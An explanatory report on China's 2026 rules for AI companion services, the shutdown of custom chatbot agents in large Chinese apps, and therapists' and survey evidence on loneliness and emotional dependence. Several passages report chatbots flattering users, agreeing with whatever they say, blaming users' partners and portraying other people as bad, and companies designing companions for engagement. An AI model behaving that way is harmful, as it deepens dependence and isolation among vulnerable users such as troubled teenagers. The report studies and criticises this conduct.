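# Therapists' views on China's 2026 AI companion rules and loneliness

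## What China's rules require and what the companies removed

An AI companion is a chatbot used for continuing emotional contact, as a friend, a partner or a relative. China's first national rules for such services, the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services ("the Measures"), took effect on 15 July 2026. Around the same date, three of the country's biggest chatbot apps, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, closed the feature that let users build their own companions. Headlines described the two events together as a Chinese ban on AI companions, and press reports in July and August presented therapists as welcoming the change or as warning that it could worsen loneliness. Both views are hard to make sense of without separating the two events, because the Measures do not ban companions for adults, and the companies themselves decided to remove user-built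 characters ("the shutdown").

### Companions, custom agents and loneliness

The companies removed custom agents, chatbot characters whose personality, voice and history the user sets. On Doubao, users could set an agent's identity, tone, field of knowledge and manner of speaking, and each agent kept its own memory of past conversations, according to *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), a report on the shutdown notice by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Xin Yanyan, a specialist in AI governance, explains in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that developers give a persona to a large language model, the software that generates the replies. Stored memory of earlier exchanges and adjustment to the user's feedback then keep that persona consistent. A user can retype the persona in a minute but can't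 so easily replace a year of accumulated memory, and much of the later dispute was about losing that memory.

Popular custom agents included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed digital therapists and copies of pop idols, according to The Star's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Many others were ordinary tools. *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (2026), a news flash from the business daily 每日经济新闻, described Doubao's agents as serving work, daily life and entertainment. People can also find companionship without a custom agent by confiding in the plain Doubao assistant, which stayed online.

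Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the relationships they have and those they want. It differs from being alone, since a student in a full dormitory may feel lonely. Clinicians would recognise emotional dependence as reliance on a companion that a person finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of their life. The Measures use the term "emotional dependence" without defining it, and they do not use the word "loneliness".

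### What the Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the Measures with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Article 2 applies them to any AI service offered to the public in China that simulates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and provides "continuous" emotional interaction. The text gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples (シティユーワ法律事務所, 2026, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, a Japanese translation of the full text). The Measures do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research unless these involve continuing emotional interaction.

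Article 8 prohibits providers from generating content that encourages or glorifies suicide and from using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. The item closest to clinicians' concerns forbids excessive catering to users that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships, but English versions disagree about whether a breach requires both harms. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, joins them with "and", while Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an analysis on an American law and policy site, treats damage to relationships as an alternative to dependence. The Chinese wording, which 郭 (2026) reproduces in a state-press summary, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, separates the elements with commas and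 allows both readings. Under the stricter reading, dependence alone is a breach, while under the looser one, a companion may not breach this item if its user depends on it heavily but keeps seeing friends.

Article 10 bars providers from designing a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. Because this ban concerns a company's goals, a companion that some users come to prefer to people does not obviously break it. Providers must also be able to warn of excessive dependence, guide users on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. The same article makes them responsible for safety throughout the life of a service, including its termination. It gives no detail about what safety at termination involves, which is unfortunate given what happened in July.

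Article 13 sets two levels of crisis response. When a provider notices that a user is in extreme emotion, its chatbot must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. When a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, or clearly expresses an intention of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in with assistance and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The final text does not require a human operator to take over, although 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), which reprints an investigation by the newspaper Economic Observer, listed this among the new duties.

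Article 14 prohibits providers from offering minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other virtual intimate relationships. This outright ban does not extend to adults. For other humanlike services, a child under 14 needs a guardian's consent, and providers must build a minor mode with time limits, reality reminders and controls for guardians.

Under Article 18, every user must be told that they are talking to an AI, and users who show signs of excessive dependence must be conspicuously reminded that they are. The chatbot must also prompt users to keep track of time after every two hours of continuous use. The text applies this prompt to all users, although Latham & Watkins lists it among the measures for those who already show dependence.

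Two articles directly concern how the use of an AI companion ends. Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their interaction data, including chat records. Article 20 requires a provider that stops a service to tell users beforehand or, if that is impossible, to publish an announcement promptly. It sets no minimum notice period and does not mention gradual withdrawal, in which use is reduced in steps, with notice and support, before access ends.

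Adults may have AI companions, including partners. Article 2 lists companionship among the services that the Measures regulate, which implies that it is legal. Under Article 6, the state encourages providers to expand into companionship for the elderly, care for young children and support for groups with particular needs. Article 15 requires providers to guide older users towards healthy use and respond to their requests for help. In *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), Huang Wenhong of a government-affiliated industry research institute said that the rules add guardrails and do not put on the brakes. All the experts the newspaper interviewed stressed that the rules do not reject custom agents.

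The law scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules' core concepts need sharper definition and that their standard for classifying vulnerable people is too simple. They would add mental condition as a factor. The current standard leaves a gap for lonely adults because the special protections go to the young and the old, so an isolated 35-year-old gets only the general ones. Just Security identifies another gap in the safety assessment that providers above a certain size must file, which has no separate category for emotional dependence.

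### What the companies removed, and when

Yuanbao, the first to act, posted a notice in mid-June and closed its agent service on 30 June, after which conversations no longer appeared in the app. These details come partly from 李 (2026), *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务*, and partly from 甄 (2026), *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行*. Doubao published its notice on the evening of 3 July and ended the feature on 15 July, giving users twelve days' notice. NetEase Cloud Music closed a companion app, Miaoshi, on 14 July.

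Qwen's agent services were to end in two stages. 每日经济新闻's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) reported on 4 July that humanlike and user-built agents would end on 10 July, and all remaining agent services on 15 July. Users with a Qwen companion would therefore lose it on the earlier date, six days after the report. By the afternoon of 4 July, the relevant pages in the Qwen and Doubao apps no longer displayed the shutdown notices, according to 吕 (2026) in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*.

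After 15 July, users could no longer chat with Doubao's agents, but they could still read and save their settings and chats from the archive. According to the notice, that access would end on 15 October. Doubao would then handle the data under its privacy policy, and nobody would be able to view or recover it in the app. Economic Observer wrote that the company would destroy the data, a claim that goes beyond the notice's wording.

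Qwen users who updated the app could export conversations and look up their agents' settings before the shutdown, 王 (2026) reported in *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能*. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* is therefore too harsh in saying that Qwen gave users nothing. But Qwen kept no archive open, so its users had to save what they wanted within days, while the agents still worked. Doubao users had three months after the shutdown to do this.

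Doubao's notice told users they could create new agents and start conversations in Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, but did not say they could move existing characters there. The Next Web likewise describes building a new agent from scratch. Economic Observer reported, without specifying which data, that ByteDance planned to let users move "some data" to Maoxiang, but that memory of past conversations could not move. Under either account, a user could copy a character's description into a new Maoxiang agent, but that agent would have no record of the earlier conversations. An unnamed ByteDance employee told Economic Observer, in a report published the day before the shutdown, that the team still had to work out migration.

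Doubao let users save conversations through screenshots and text export, but the process was slow because no single command saved a whole history. One user with an estimated tens of thousands of messages would have had to scroll through and tick them one by one. Article 16 of the Measures gives users a right to take their data out, although The Next Web concludes that they have none. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, also lists copying chat histories among users' rights. However, Article 16 does not require a convenient format or require a company to hand over a character in a form that another app can run. It is at least arguable whether ticking messages one at a time satisfies the article.

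### How many people lost a companion

Nobody has published a figure. Two large numbers fill the gap in much of the coverage, and neither counts relationships.

No published count supports Just Security's statement that millions of users had built relationships with custom agents, though it may be true. The Next Web, citing the data firm QuestMobile, gives 382 million monthly users for Doubao and 167 million for Qwen in May 2026. Those figures cover everyone who used the apps, including people who opened them to translate a menu or draft an email. In 2024, when Doubao had 26 million monthly users, ByteDance said the app had more than 8 million agents, and it has not updated the count since. The number of people who had relationships with those agents can't be worked out from that count, because some agents were office helpers, some people will have built several, and others presumably soon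 abandoned theirs.

Maoxiang, a dedicated companion app, had about 3.9 million monthly users in June, down from a peak above 6 million, according to The Next Web. A ranking cited by Economic Observer puts its average daily users in May at 257,000. These figures come from different trackers and can only be compared roughly, but they suggest that most people who use such an app in a given month don't open it every day. A founder who had closed a companion start-up serving mainly users abroad told Economic Observer that most of its users also had no deep tie to the product. The founder said many opened several characters without typing anything, and those who stayed usually wanted two or three characters.

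The attached minority could still be large in absolute terms, since one per cent of Doubao's users would be nearly four million people. But any claim about how much loneliness the shutdown caused nationwide lacks the most basic figure, the number of users who were attached.

### Why remove the feature instead of adapting it

Explaining the removals, Doubao cited a "product function adjustment" and Qwen attributed its 10 July removal to upgrades and maintenance. Neither mentioned the Measures. The ByteDance employee who spoke to Economic Observer said the Measures were the direct cause, because the compliance demands were very high and the risk too great. This account comes from one anonymous source, but the matching dates make it easy to believe.

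Outside experts most often cite cost as the reason for the shutdown. In February, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026) that the draft could bring significant new compliance burdens. After the shutdown, Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长*, that high compliance costs and uncertain risk were the core reasons. Xue also blamed the vagueness of "emotional interaction", which people understand differently, and thought that companies preferred stopping the service to guessing what was allowed. The Measures provide for tolerant supervision graded by type of service, but 吕 noted that the detailed standards had not yet appeared in early July.

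The vagueness is a bigger problem for general-purpose apps. Their users had built a vast number of agents for all sorts of purposes, and an agent's label does not show how people use it. The ByteDance employee gave the example of agents for practising spoken English, which some users had steered into romantic conversations. An app that removed only its companions would still have had to monitor its tools for such use. This would explain why Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao took down agents of every kind, including tools that Article 2 exempts.

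Lack of time may also have contributed to the removals. Someone who works on content safety for AI products told 李 that the Measures required new safety assessments and that the large companies withdrew their agents before completing them. Under Article 22, a provider must file such an assessment when it launches a humanlike service, adds related features, or reaches either a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Doubao and Qwen are far above both user thresholds.

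Companies probably had more to fear from losing a service or an app than from the fines. Where no other law sets a punishment, fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) where a breach endangers life or health and causes harm. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service concerned, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules, delisting them if necessary. Several observers inferred that a company with hundreds of millions of users in one app has good reason to keep its riskiest feature elsewhere. The lawyer He Qianggao told Economic Observer that physical separation was the cleanest solution currently available, and pointed to the split between Doubao and Maoxiang as a model. An AI compliance researcher suggested to Li that ByteDance was isolating risk in this way.

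The companies may also have had a financial motive. 鲍's *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* cites unnamed analysts who say that casual chat with niche characters uses a lot of computing power and earns little. Doubao had introduced paid features for office work in late June, and Qwen was seeking business customers. On this view, the Measures gave the companies an occasion to drop a feature they no longer wanted to pay for. This explanation is plausible, but no company has confirmed it. It fits Alibaba better than ByteDance, which sent its users to another companion app.

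Some companies were evidently able to adapt. MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye, told Economic Observer that it had drawn up a compliance plan and expected no major changes to its business. Maoxiang and Coze, ByteDance's platform for building agents, continued to let users create humanlike characters. 吕 reports that users complained at the time, asking why Doubao could not verify ages or charge for the service instead of closing it. The Measures made it more burdensome to keep custom agents inside a large all-purpose app but did not forbid it.

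### Official aims and a suspected one

The aims in Article 1 are the healthy development of these services, national security, the public interest and the protection of citizens' rights. According to 李's summary of the regulator's published questions and answers, officials said humanlike AI had great potential in areas such as care for children and company for the old, but posed dangers to minors' physical and mental health, information security, users' lives and ethical standards. Xinhua's report focused on emotional dependence and cited a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people.

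Some members of the public suspected a different motive, that the government wanted to steer young adults away from artificial partners and towards marriage and children because births are falling. The Measures do not mention marriage, births or population, and neither do the official reasons that 李 reports. Article 10's provision against replacing social contact would be consistent with such a policy, but it is equally consistent with the stated concern about dependence. The ban on virtual partners fits the suspicion poorly because it covers only people under 18, while a campaign for more births would need to reach adults.

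## What TechRadar reported, and the one therapist it quoted

TechRadar's *China is banning AI-generated companions to encourage users to form real-life relationships*, a July news story on a consumer technology site, presents the suspicion about births almost as fact. The writer, Rowan Davies, first says the rules exist because not enough babies are being born, then calls this one likely cause. The headline also says that therapists think the change is "for the best". On 17 August the site published *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful*, an interview by Becca Caddy. One version of its headline said that a ban could worsen loneliness.

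Both articles rely on one clinician, Amy Sutton, a counsellor in the UK, although their headlines could give the impression that therapists had split into two camps. Sutton distrusts the products, understands why people use them, and doubts that restricting them would deal with the underlying problem.

### The July headline and a May interview

Davies took Sutton's words from an interview TechRadar did in May for a different story, about a UK user who turned to ChatGPT for help with mental health struggles and fell in love with it. Sutton called this "a failing of human services" and did not credit the technology with any inherent benefit. Sutton also said that companion apps aim for maximum engagement to keep users "subscribed and enthralled", and that nobody designed ChatGPT as a therapeutic intervention.

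None of these remarks mentions China. In May the Measures did not yet apply and no company had announced a shutdown, so Sutton can't have been approving one.

The quotations are consistent with support for some kinds of limit. A counsellor who thinks companies build companions to keep users hooked might well support a rule against inducing dependence, but might also object to cutting those users off at twelve days' notice. Sutton said nothing in May that settles this. If anything, the remark about human services weighs against the headline, because removing a chatbot does not repair the services whose failure sent people to it.

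Other parts of the July story are imprecise in the same way. According to the headline, China is "banning" companions, but Davies writes further down that the companies disabled features instead of complying with the new rules. According to a summary line at the top, AI tools can no longer "induce emotions", but the rule Davies quotes concerns emotional dependence. Davies also retells Bloomberg's account of a 19-year-old student who cried every day after losing an AI partner of more than a year. Davies quotes no clinician on the student's distress, and the only therapist in the story was talking about someone else.

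### Sutton's argument in August

Caddy asked Sutton whether other countries should restrict AI companions as China has. Sutton began by saying that people want AI companions because communities have lost the places where people used to meet, and because services for those who are struggling are limited.

British evidence supports the point about services. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a briefing by the suicide-prevention charity, reports that more people in the UK are using chatbots to support their mental health, often because long waits for the National Health Service (NHS) leave them no other treatment. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), a post by a public policy school at Cambridge, cites an analysis of NHS data by another charity, Rethink Mental Illness, which found that 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health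 treatment, compared with 2,059 waiting that long for elective physical care. Sutton's account of demand would need separate evidence for China.

Better services and more places to meet may also remove only some of the demand. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, question the common assumption that people deliberately seek emotional support from AI because they are lonely. They describe people who become dependent through routine use. The Doubao users who steered English-practice agents into romance seem to have started the same way.

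Sutton argues that being accepted without judgment can mean something to people even when the listener is a machine. This claim is about the user's experience and doesn't require the user to believe that the machine understands. Sara Megan Kay, who discovered the companion app Replika in 2021 and calls her Replika companion her husband, made a similar point in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). "We're lonely, not stupid," Kay said, and she said most people who choose AI for companionship know exactly what they are getting into.

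A companion may also let people practise being vulnerable. Someone who has never told anyone about a humiliation or a fear might first type it to a chatbot and later manage to tell a friend. The benefit depends on their telling the friend, and there is a little evidence that such practice can carry over. Axios describes a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversations with a specialised chatbot, Noora, and developed empathy skills that transferred to real encounters. But Noora's makers intended it as practice for talking to people. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi.AI, told Axios that AI models affirm whatever a user tells them and that this remains the hardest problem in companion AI. Someone who confides in such a chatbot gets practice in speaking openly, but very little in facing disagreement or rejection, which is presumably what makes confiding in people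 hard.

Sutton's last point is that most companies build companions to retain users, not to help them leave. The psychiatrist and bioethicist Jodi Halpern made a similar criticism to Michigan Public (2025), saying that companies often design these bots for engagement rather than mental health, which means more reassurance, validation and even flirtation. This weakens the hope that people could use companions to practice for relationships with other people. A companion that worked well as practice would lose its user to those relationships, and a company that depends on subscriptions has little reason to build one.

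TechRadar reports that Sutton wants more regulation that addresses these causes. A law on chatbots can address the last of them, as the Measures do by banning addictive design, so Sutton's position is compatible with much of what China has done. Such a law cannot reopen a community centre or shorten a waiting list, however. The Bennett School post argues that Britain's Online Safety Act deals with content and child protection but neglects the design that leads users to believe a chatbot cares about them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has since taken up the subject in a November discussion paper. The paper accompanies Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a collection of research on how people in the UK use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety.

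### What follows if a companion meets a need

Sutton told Caddy that a ban "may just push the issue elsewhere". The headline about worsening loneliness is a much stronger claim. If people take the same need to another app, or go back to living with it, the problem hasn't necessarily grown. A ban would make people lonelier only if companions had been reducing their loneliness and whatever they turned to afterwards helped less. The first condition is disputed. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in which such use may have deepened loneliness over time.

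If a companion meets a need, as Sutton assumes, then a user who loses it has lost something that mattered, and telling them it was only software doesn't help. Anyone who proposes taking companions away should also be able to say how users will meet that need instead.

But a companion can meet a need badly. It can comfort someone every evening and, by doing so, make them less likely to ring a friend. The premise also doesn't show that only a chatbot could provide the comfort, or that a company must be free to design the chatbot however it likes. One could accept everything Sutton says about being heard and still want strict limits on retention tricks. Criticism of those tricks doesn't make the comfort worthless, so it doesn't justify the July headline's "for the best".

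Neither article reports what Sutton thinks of the shutdown itself. Caddy asked about policy in other countries, where governments could still choose how much notice and support users get. Doubao's and Qwen's users had no choice about either, and Sutton's general doubt about bans is not a judgement on how those companies treated them. The August article's closing lines, about the gap underlying the use of companions, are Caddy's own.

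TechRadar also asked a second therapist about China that month, in an article on another subject. *When AI dating goes wrong* (2026) interviews Jaime Bronstein, a psychotherapist who serves as relationship expert for EVA AI, a company that sells AI partners. Bronstein disliked "anybody playing God" and said that a person who just wants an AI relationship should be able to have one. This is an argument from personal freedom, and it would hold even if companions did nothing for loneliness. Bronstein has a commercial tie to AI companions and said that regional culture was not usually a focus of the work. Like Sutton, Bronstein values companions as practice but thinks therapy should remain human. The interview does not support either headline.

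### Where the usage figures come from

Caddy writes that over 70% of adults in the UK and US and 72% of American teenagers use AI companions, but gives no source for either figure. If that many adults already used companions, restrictions would affect most of the adult population, so it matters what the surveys counted.

The teenage figure matches Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), a survey by an American children's media organisation. Of those aged 13 to 17, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and just over half did so at least a few times a month. Only about one in three had used one for social interaction and relationships, a category that includes role-play and conversation practice. In a newer Gallup survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a similar share (33%) had used AI as a companion, according to Gault (2026) in *Massive New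 Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

The 70% figure for adults probably comes from a US and UK survey by Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge. Axios reports that nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds in that survey had some experience with AI chatbots for companionship. But fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

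Other surveys of American adults come out far lower, and the results fall as the question narrows:

- **Ever tried a companion app:** 35%, with 8% calling themselves frequent users, in Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026).
- **Used a chatbot for any of several personal purposes:** 27%, in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). The purposes included amusement, as well as company when lonely.
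- **Used chatbots for companionship:** 4%, against 10% for emotional support or advice, in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Shimabukuro (2026) cites it in arguing that the 27% answers a much wider question.
- **Ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot:** 6%, in Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025).

British results vary just as widely. The government's AI Security Institute surveyed more than 2,000 adults and found that one in three had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, but only one in 25 did so daily, according to TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025). The Bennett School author's survey of 750 people found that nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support, and one in 50 had chosen time with an AI companion over time with a real person. In YouGov's *Younger consumers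 show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low*, only 14% of consumers were at least somewhat familiar with AI companions. That is hard to reconcile with 70% having used one, unless the 70% includes a lot of ordinary chatbot use.

Sutton's argument is about people who go to a chatbot to feel heard, and perhaps keep going back. In surveys that measured something close to this, between one in 25 and one in ten adults reported it. Even the lower share is roughly ten million people in the United States.

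## The case for limiting dependence on AI companions

A 15-year-old girl in psychotherapy at Beijing Anding Hospital, a psychiatric hospital, kept bringing up a crucial friend who turned out to be a chatbot. The friend was always online, always understood her and hardly ever disagreed. Her therapist, Xu Gaoyang, noticed that it never appeared in any real-life scene she described, and when Xu asked further, she admitted what it was. 北京日报's *AI更能共情孩子？* (2026), the fullest account of the case, gives her the pseudonym Ranran.

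Ranran had no close friends at school, rarely went out with classmates and never told her parents what was on her mind. When something upset her, she typed long messages to the chatbot and waited for comfort. Xu accepts that the comfort calmed her quickly and made up for some of the loneliness that followed her setbacks with people. But the chatbot went along with her mood and kept telling her to be herself, which for Ranran meant continuing to avoid people. Xu believes this hardened the avoidance and made her emotional problems worse. This is a better argument for limits than the claim that a chatbot's comfort is fake, since fake comfort would have given Ranran less reason to keep going back.

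Xu says that adolescent patients who rely too heavily on AI chat have become clearly more common in the past two years, but gives no figures. Zheng Yi, the hospital's chief expert in child psychiatry, roughly estimated in 孙厚铭's *比沉迷游戏更隐蔽，“你已经被完全控制了”* (2026) that about 70% of the hospital's adolescent patients have some degree of internet addiction, and that 20 to 30% of those are addicted to chatting with AI. Together, these estimates imply that about 14 to 21% of all its adolescent patients are addicted to AI chat. Shi Daoming, a psychotherapist at Anding, told 人民日报健康客户端 in *AI成青少年“聊天搭子”？* (2026) that most of the young patients who confide in AI already had emotional problems or another disorder, and that they shared a lack of acceptance and support from people their own age.

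All three clinicians work at the same hospital, so their accounts support each other less than accounts from three cities would. 人民日报's *15岁女生因情绪问题就医，反复提到“至关重要的朋友”，竟然是AI？* (2026) and Beijing Review's *Heart meets bot* (2026) also retell Ranran's story, so someone who sees it in several places could easily mistake one patient for many.

### How comfort could turn into dependence

Clinicians elsewhere in China describe nearly the same process. A chatbot answers at once and takes the user's side, and the user comes back for the relief this brings. After a while, other people seem slow and difficult by comparison. The user spends less time with them and gets less practice at dealing with them, which makes the chatbot even more attractive.

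This kind of relief appeals most to people who are tired of managing others' reactions, according to Shen Jiahong, a registered supervisor with the Chinese Psychological Society. In People's Daily Online's *Young Chinese workers are turning to AI for emotional support* (2026), Shen said that employees spend the day appearing professional, stable and sociable, and then lack the energy for relationships that require explanation, waiting and risk. Tan Yingying, an office worker in the article, showed a chatbot the record of a disagreement with a colleague. It replied that she had done very well and should keep being herself, almost the same advice that Ranran's chatbot gave to a girl in psychiatric care.

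Xu Ke, a clinical psychologist, told People's Daily Online of a "negative reinforcement loop". In behavioural psychology, negative reinforcement means that a behaviour grows stronger because it removes something unpleasant. In *“我想听什么，AI就说什么，那为什么不可以呢？”* (2026), a 正面AI feature based on interviews with dozens of users and seven counsellors, a 28-year-old designer called Wanzi described what this can feel like. Whenever an emotional problem came up, Wanzi's first impulse was to get online and tell ChatGPT about it, and Wanzi felt unable to control the urge.

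Some users then become disappointed in other people. Zhang Xinyu, a teacher in Urumqi, told People's Daily Online about becoming less patient since starting to confide in AI. When people are slow to follow, Zhang sometimes thinks it would be easier to ask the chatbot. A ten-year-old boy in the People's Daily report asked his father why he couldn't talk the way AI does. Wanzi's chatbot criticized people in Wanzi's life. It suggested that a former partner might be autistic, and Wanzi said it often portrayed others as bad people, which made the real world seem dangerous.

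The last part of the process worries clinicians most. Shi argues that adolescents learn to negotiate and handle conflict through friction with other people, and that a chatbot, which offers almost none, deprives them of practice. Huang Xuebing, who heads the clinical psychology centre at Peking University Sixth Hospital, told 孙厚铭 that a therapist can accept a patient's feelings without agreeing with the patient, and can still use reality to help them change how they think and act. A teenager who gets only agreement may withdraw further into a private world. In *游戏之后，我们要开始担心孩子对AI上瘾吗？* (赵子坤, 2026), Zheng gives the example of a child who already thinks life has no value and whose chatbot keeps confirming it.

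The early steps are harmless in themselves, since people also go back to a good friend because it makes them feel better. Shen, who calls the pattern "compensatory dependence", says it becomes dangerous when AI starts replacing relationships instead of supplementing them. This account includes no estimate of how many users reach that point. Researchers have tested parts of this account in experiments, but the clinicians rely on what they see in patients and what users say about their own habits.

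All of these steps can happen without a custom agent. Wanzi was using ChatGPT, and a general assistant can flatter as well as a virtual boyfriend can. Limiting flattery would address the process clinicians describe, but removing only user-built characters would let much of it continue.

### Counsellors whose clients also talk to AI

Chen Kehan, a Beijing therapist with 20 years' experience, has clients who use AI to interpret their sessions, according to Sixth Tone's *We Need to Talk About AI*. One ran transcripts of about a dozen sessions through it, decided that Chen didn't like her, and left. Another said that six months of talking to DeepSeek had improved her condition, but in person she was deeply withdrawn and struggled to connect with people. Her therapy ended after five or six visits.

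Chen compares AI to a psychological greenhouse, in which users feel understood without having to change. A therapist sometimes has to make a client uncomfortable on purpose, for example by confronting signs of hidden self-harm. Chen thinks AI instead accommodates the destructive pattern.

Liu Qi, a counsellor for four years, drew a similar contrast for 正面AI. Clients often ask what kind of person they are. Liu tries to find out why they want to know, and avoids labels because people who share one can differ enormously. Chatbots readily supply labels, and most often told the users in the feature that they were highly sensitive. The product manager of an AI therapy app said the team had brought in professional counsellors to help the app ask exploratory questions, but that the most frequent feedback was a request to stop asking and give a definite answer. A company could therefore encourage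 dependence without intending to, just by giving users what they ask for.

Li Yuting, a part-time therapist in Wuhan whose main job is managing algorithm products at a tech company, is more relaxed. Li told Sixth Tone that sessions now feel as if three people were in the room, and that it takes work to separate a client's own thoughts from the chatbot's. But if someone functions well and feels their problems are solved, Li said, "you cannot make their choices for them".

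Sixth Tone's two main user stories fit both views. Wei Bo, who has depression, talked to ChatGPT for up to 12 hours a day at the lowest points. Wei has since stopped seeing doctors and feels no need for the prescribed medication, which would alarm most clinicians. But Wei also works as a photographer, has adopted a dog and says life is moving forward. Doubao constantly praised Xiao Yun, who has severe depression, and blamed her husband for every argument. In May her doctor reduced her medication. These stories don't show whether the chatbots helped, did harm or made little difference.

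### What 8,563 pupils said

Sun Hongyan, a researcher at the China Youth and Children Research Center, and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 8,563 pupils between June and August 2025. Xinhua cited the survey when the Measures took effect. Sun's own article, *中小学生使用人工智能的影响因素与核心能力* (2026), describes multi-stage random sampling, which usually means drawing areas first, then schools, then pupils. The sample covered urban and rural pupils from primary to senior secondary school in Beijing, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Henan, Sichuan, Shaanxi and Liaoning.

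In Sun's wording, 21.5% of pupils said they "want to chat with AI and don't want to chat with real people", and 46.4% said that when something troubles them they only want to ask AI. Press versions of the first statement vary. *当AI偷走孩子的心，家校如何补位* (李瑞璇, 2026) and Xinhua report that these pupils "only" want to chat with AI, while Beijing Review reports that they "would rather talk to AI than to real people". The differences matter because a child who would rather talk to AI may still be quite happy to talk to people.

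Reports also disagree about whom the percentages describe. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), another Beijing Review article, presents the figure of more than 20% as a share of all respondents, whereas 人民日报 applies the 46.4% to pupils who use AI. Sun's article just says "students". *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* (Zou, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents used AI to complete homework, which is impossible if only 61.7% of the sample had used AI. The 71% must refer to users, and the 21.5% probably does too. If so, the children who didn't want to talk to people made up about 13% of the whole sample, or some 1,100 pupils instead of 1,800.

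The preference for AI was much more common among children under strain. It was 29.6 percentage points higher among pupils with very high psychological stress than among those with very little, and 25.1 points higher among pupils with very bad relations with their parents than among those with very good ones. 李瑞璇 reports that 51.2% of pupils on poor terms with their teachers only wanted to chat with AI, nearly 30 points higher than the share among pupils on good terms.

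Sun reads such results as a vicious circle, in which weak social skills push a child towards AI and reliance on AI weakens those skills further. The figures are consistent with this, but they would look the same if unhappy children turned to AI and it had no effect on them, or if depression caused both the trouble at home and the wish to avoid people. A questionnaire that pupils fill in once can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't record what came first. Its questions were also about AI in general, so the answers cover homework helpers as well as companions.

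Sun found that 36.6% of children whose parents firmly oppose AI said they wanted to rely on it instead of thinking for themselves, compared with 19.5% of children whose parents support its use and discuss it. Sun concludes that prohibition increases the risks and makes them harder to see. However, some of these parents may have banned AI because their child was already relying on it.

### Why minors are a special case

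Zheng argues that adolescents need protection because the brain systems that drive emotion develop faster than those responsible for judgment and self-control. A teenager can therefore form a strong attachment before being able to control it. Sun adds that children build their sense of themselves from how others react to them, so those who receive only praise will be badly prepared for criticism.

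Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults are more prone to emotional attachment because AI is always available, patient and compliant. These qualities can also help people. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old with a poor memory, who feels more at ease with a smart speaker that keeps answering when she repeats questions.

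Primary pupils in the survey were the most likely to say they only wanted to chat with AI, at over 24%, according to 李瑞璇. Zheng, however, says that younger children rarely develop serious problems and that the troubled cases seen in the clinic are mostly aged 12 to 16, with slightly more girls than boys. Many of the children who told Sun's team that they preferred AI will therefore probably not become patients, since a young child may say this just because they enjoy a chatbot's stories.

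Article 14 of the Measures already bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, but Ranran's chatbot was a friend, and it is unclear whether a friend counts as a virtual intimate relationship. The Measures also require a minor mode, but a Beijing secondary pupil told 人民日报 that with it switched on, AI was useful only for homework questions. In the interview with 赵子坤, Sun asked whether a 16-year-old would let a parent turn it on. Sun also suspects that chatbots flatter children more in this mode, but offers no measurements. Zheng doubts that such modes can work and would prefer chatbots designed with medical expertise.

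### What the clinicians would limit

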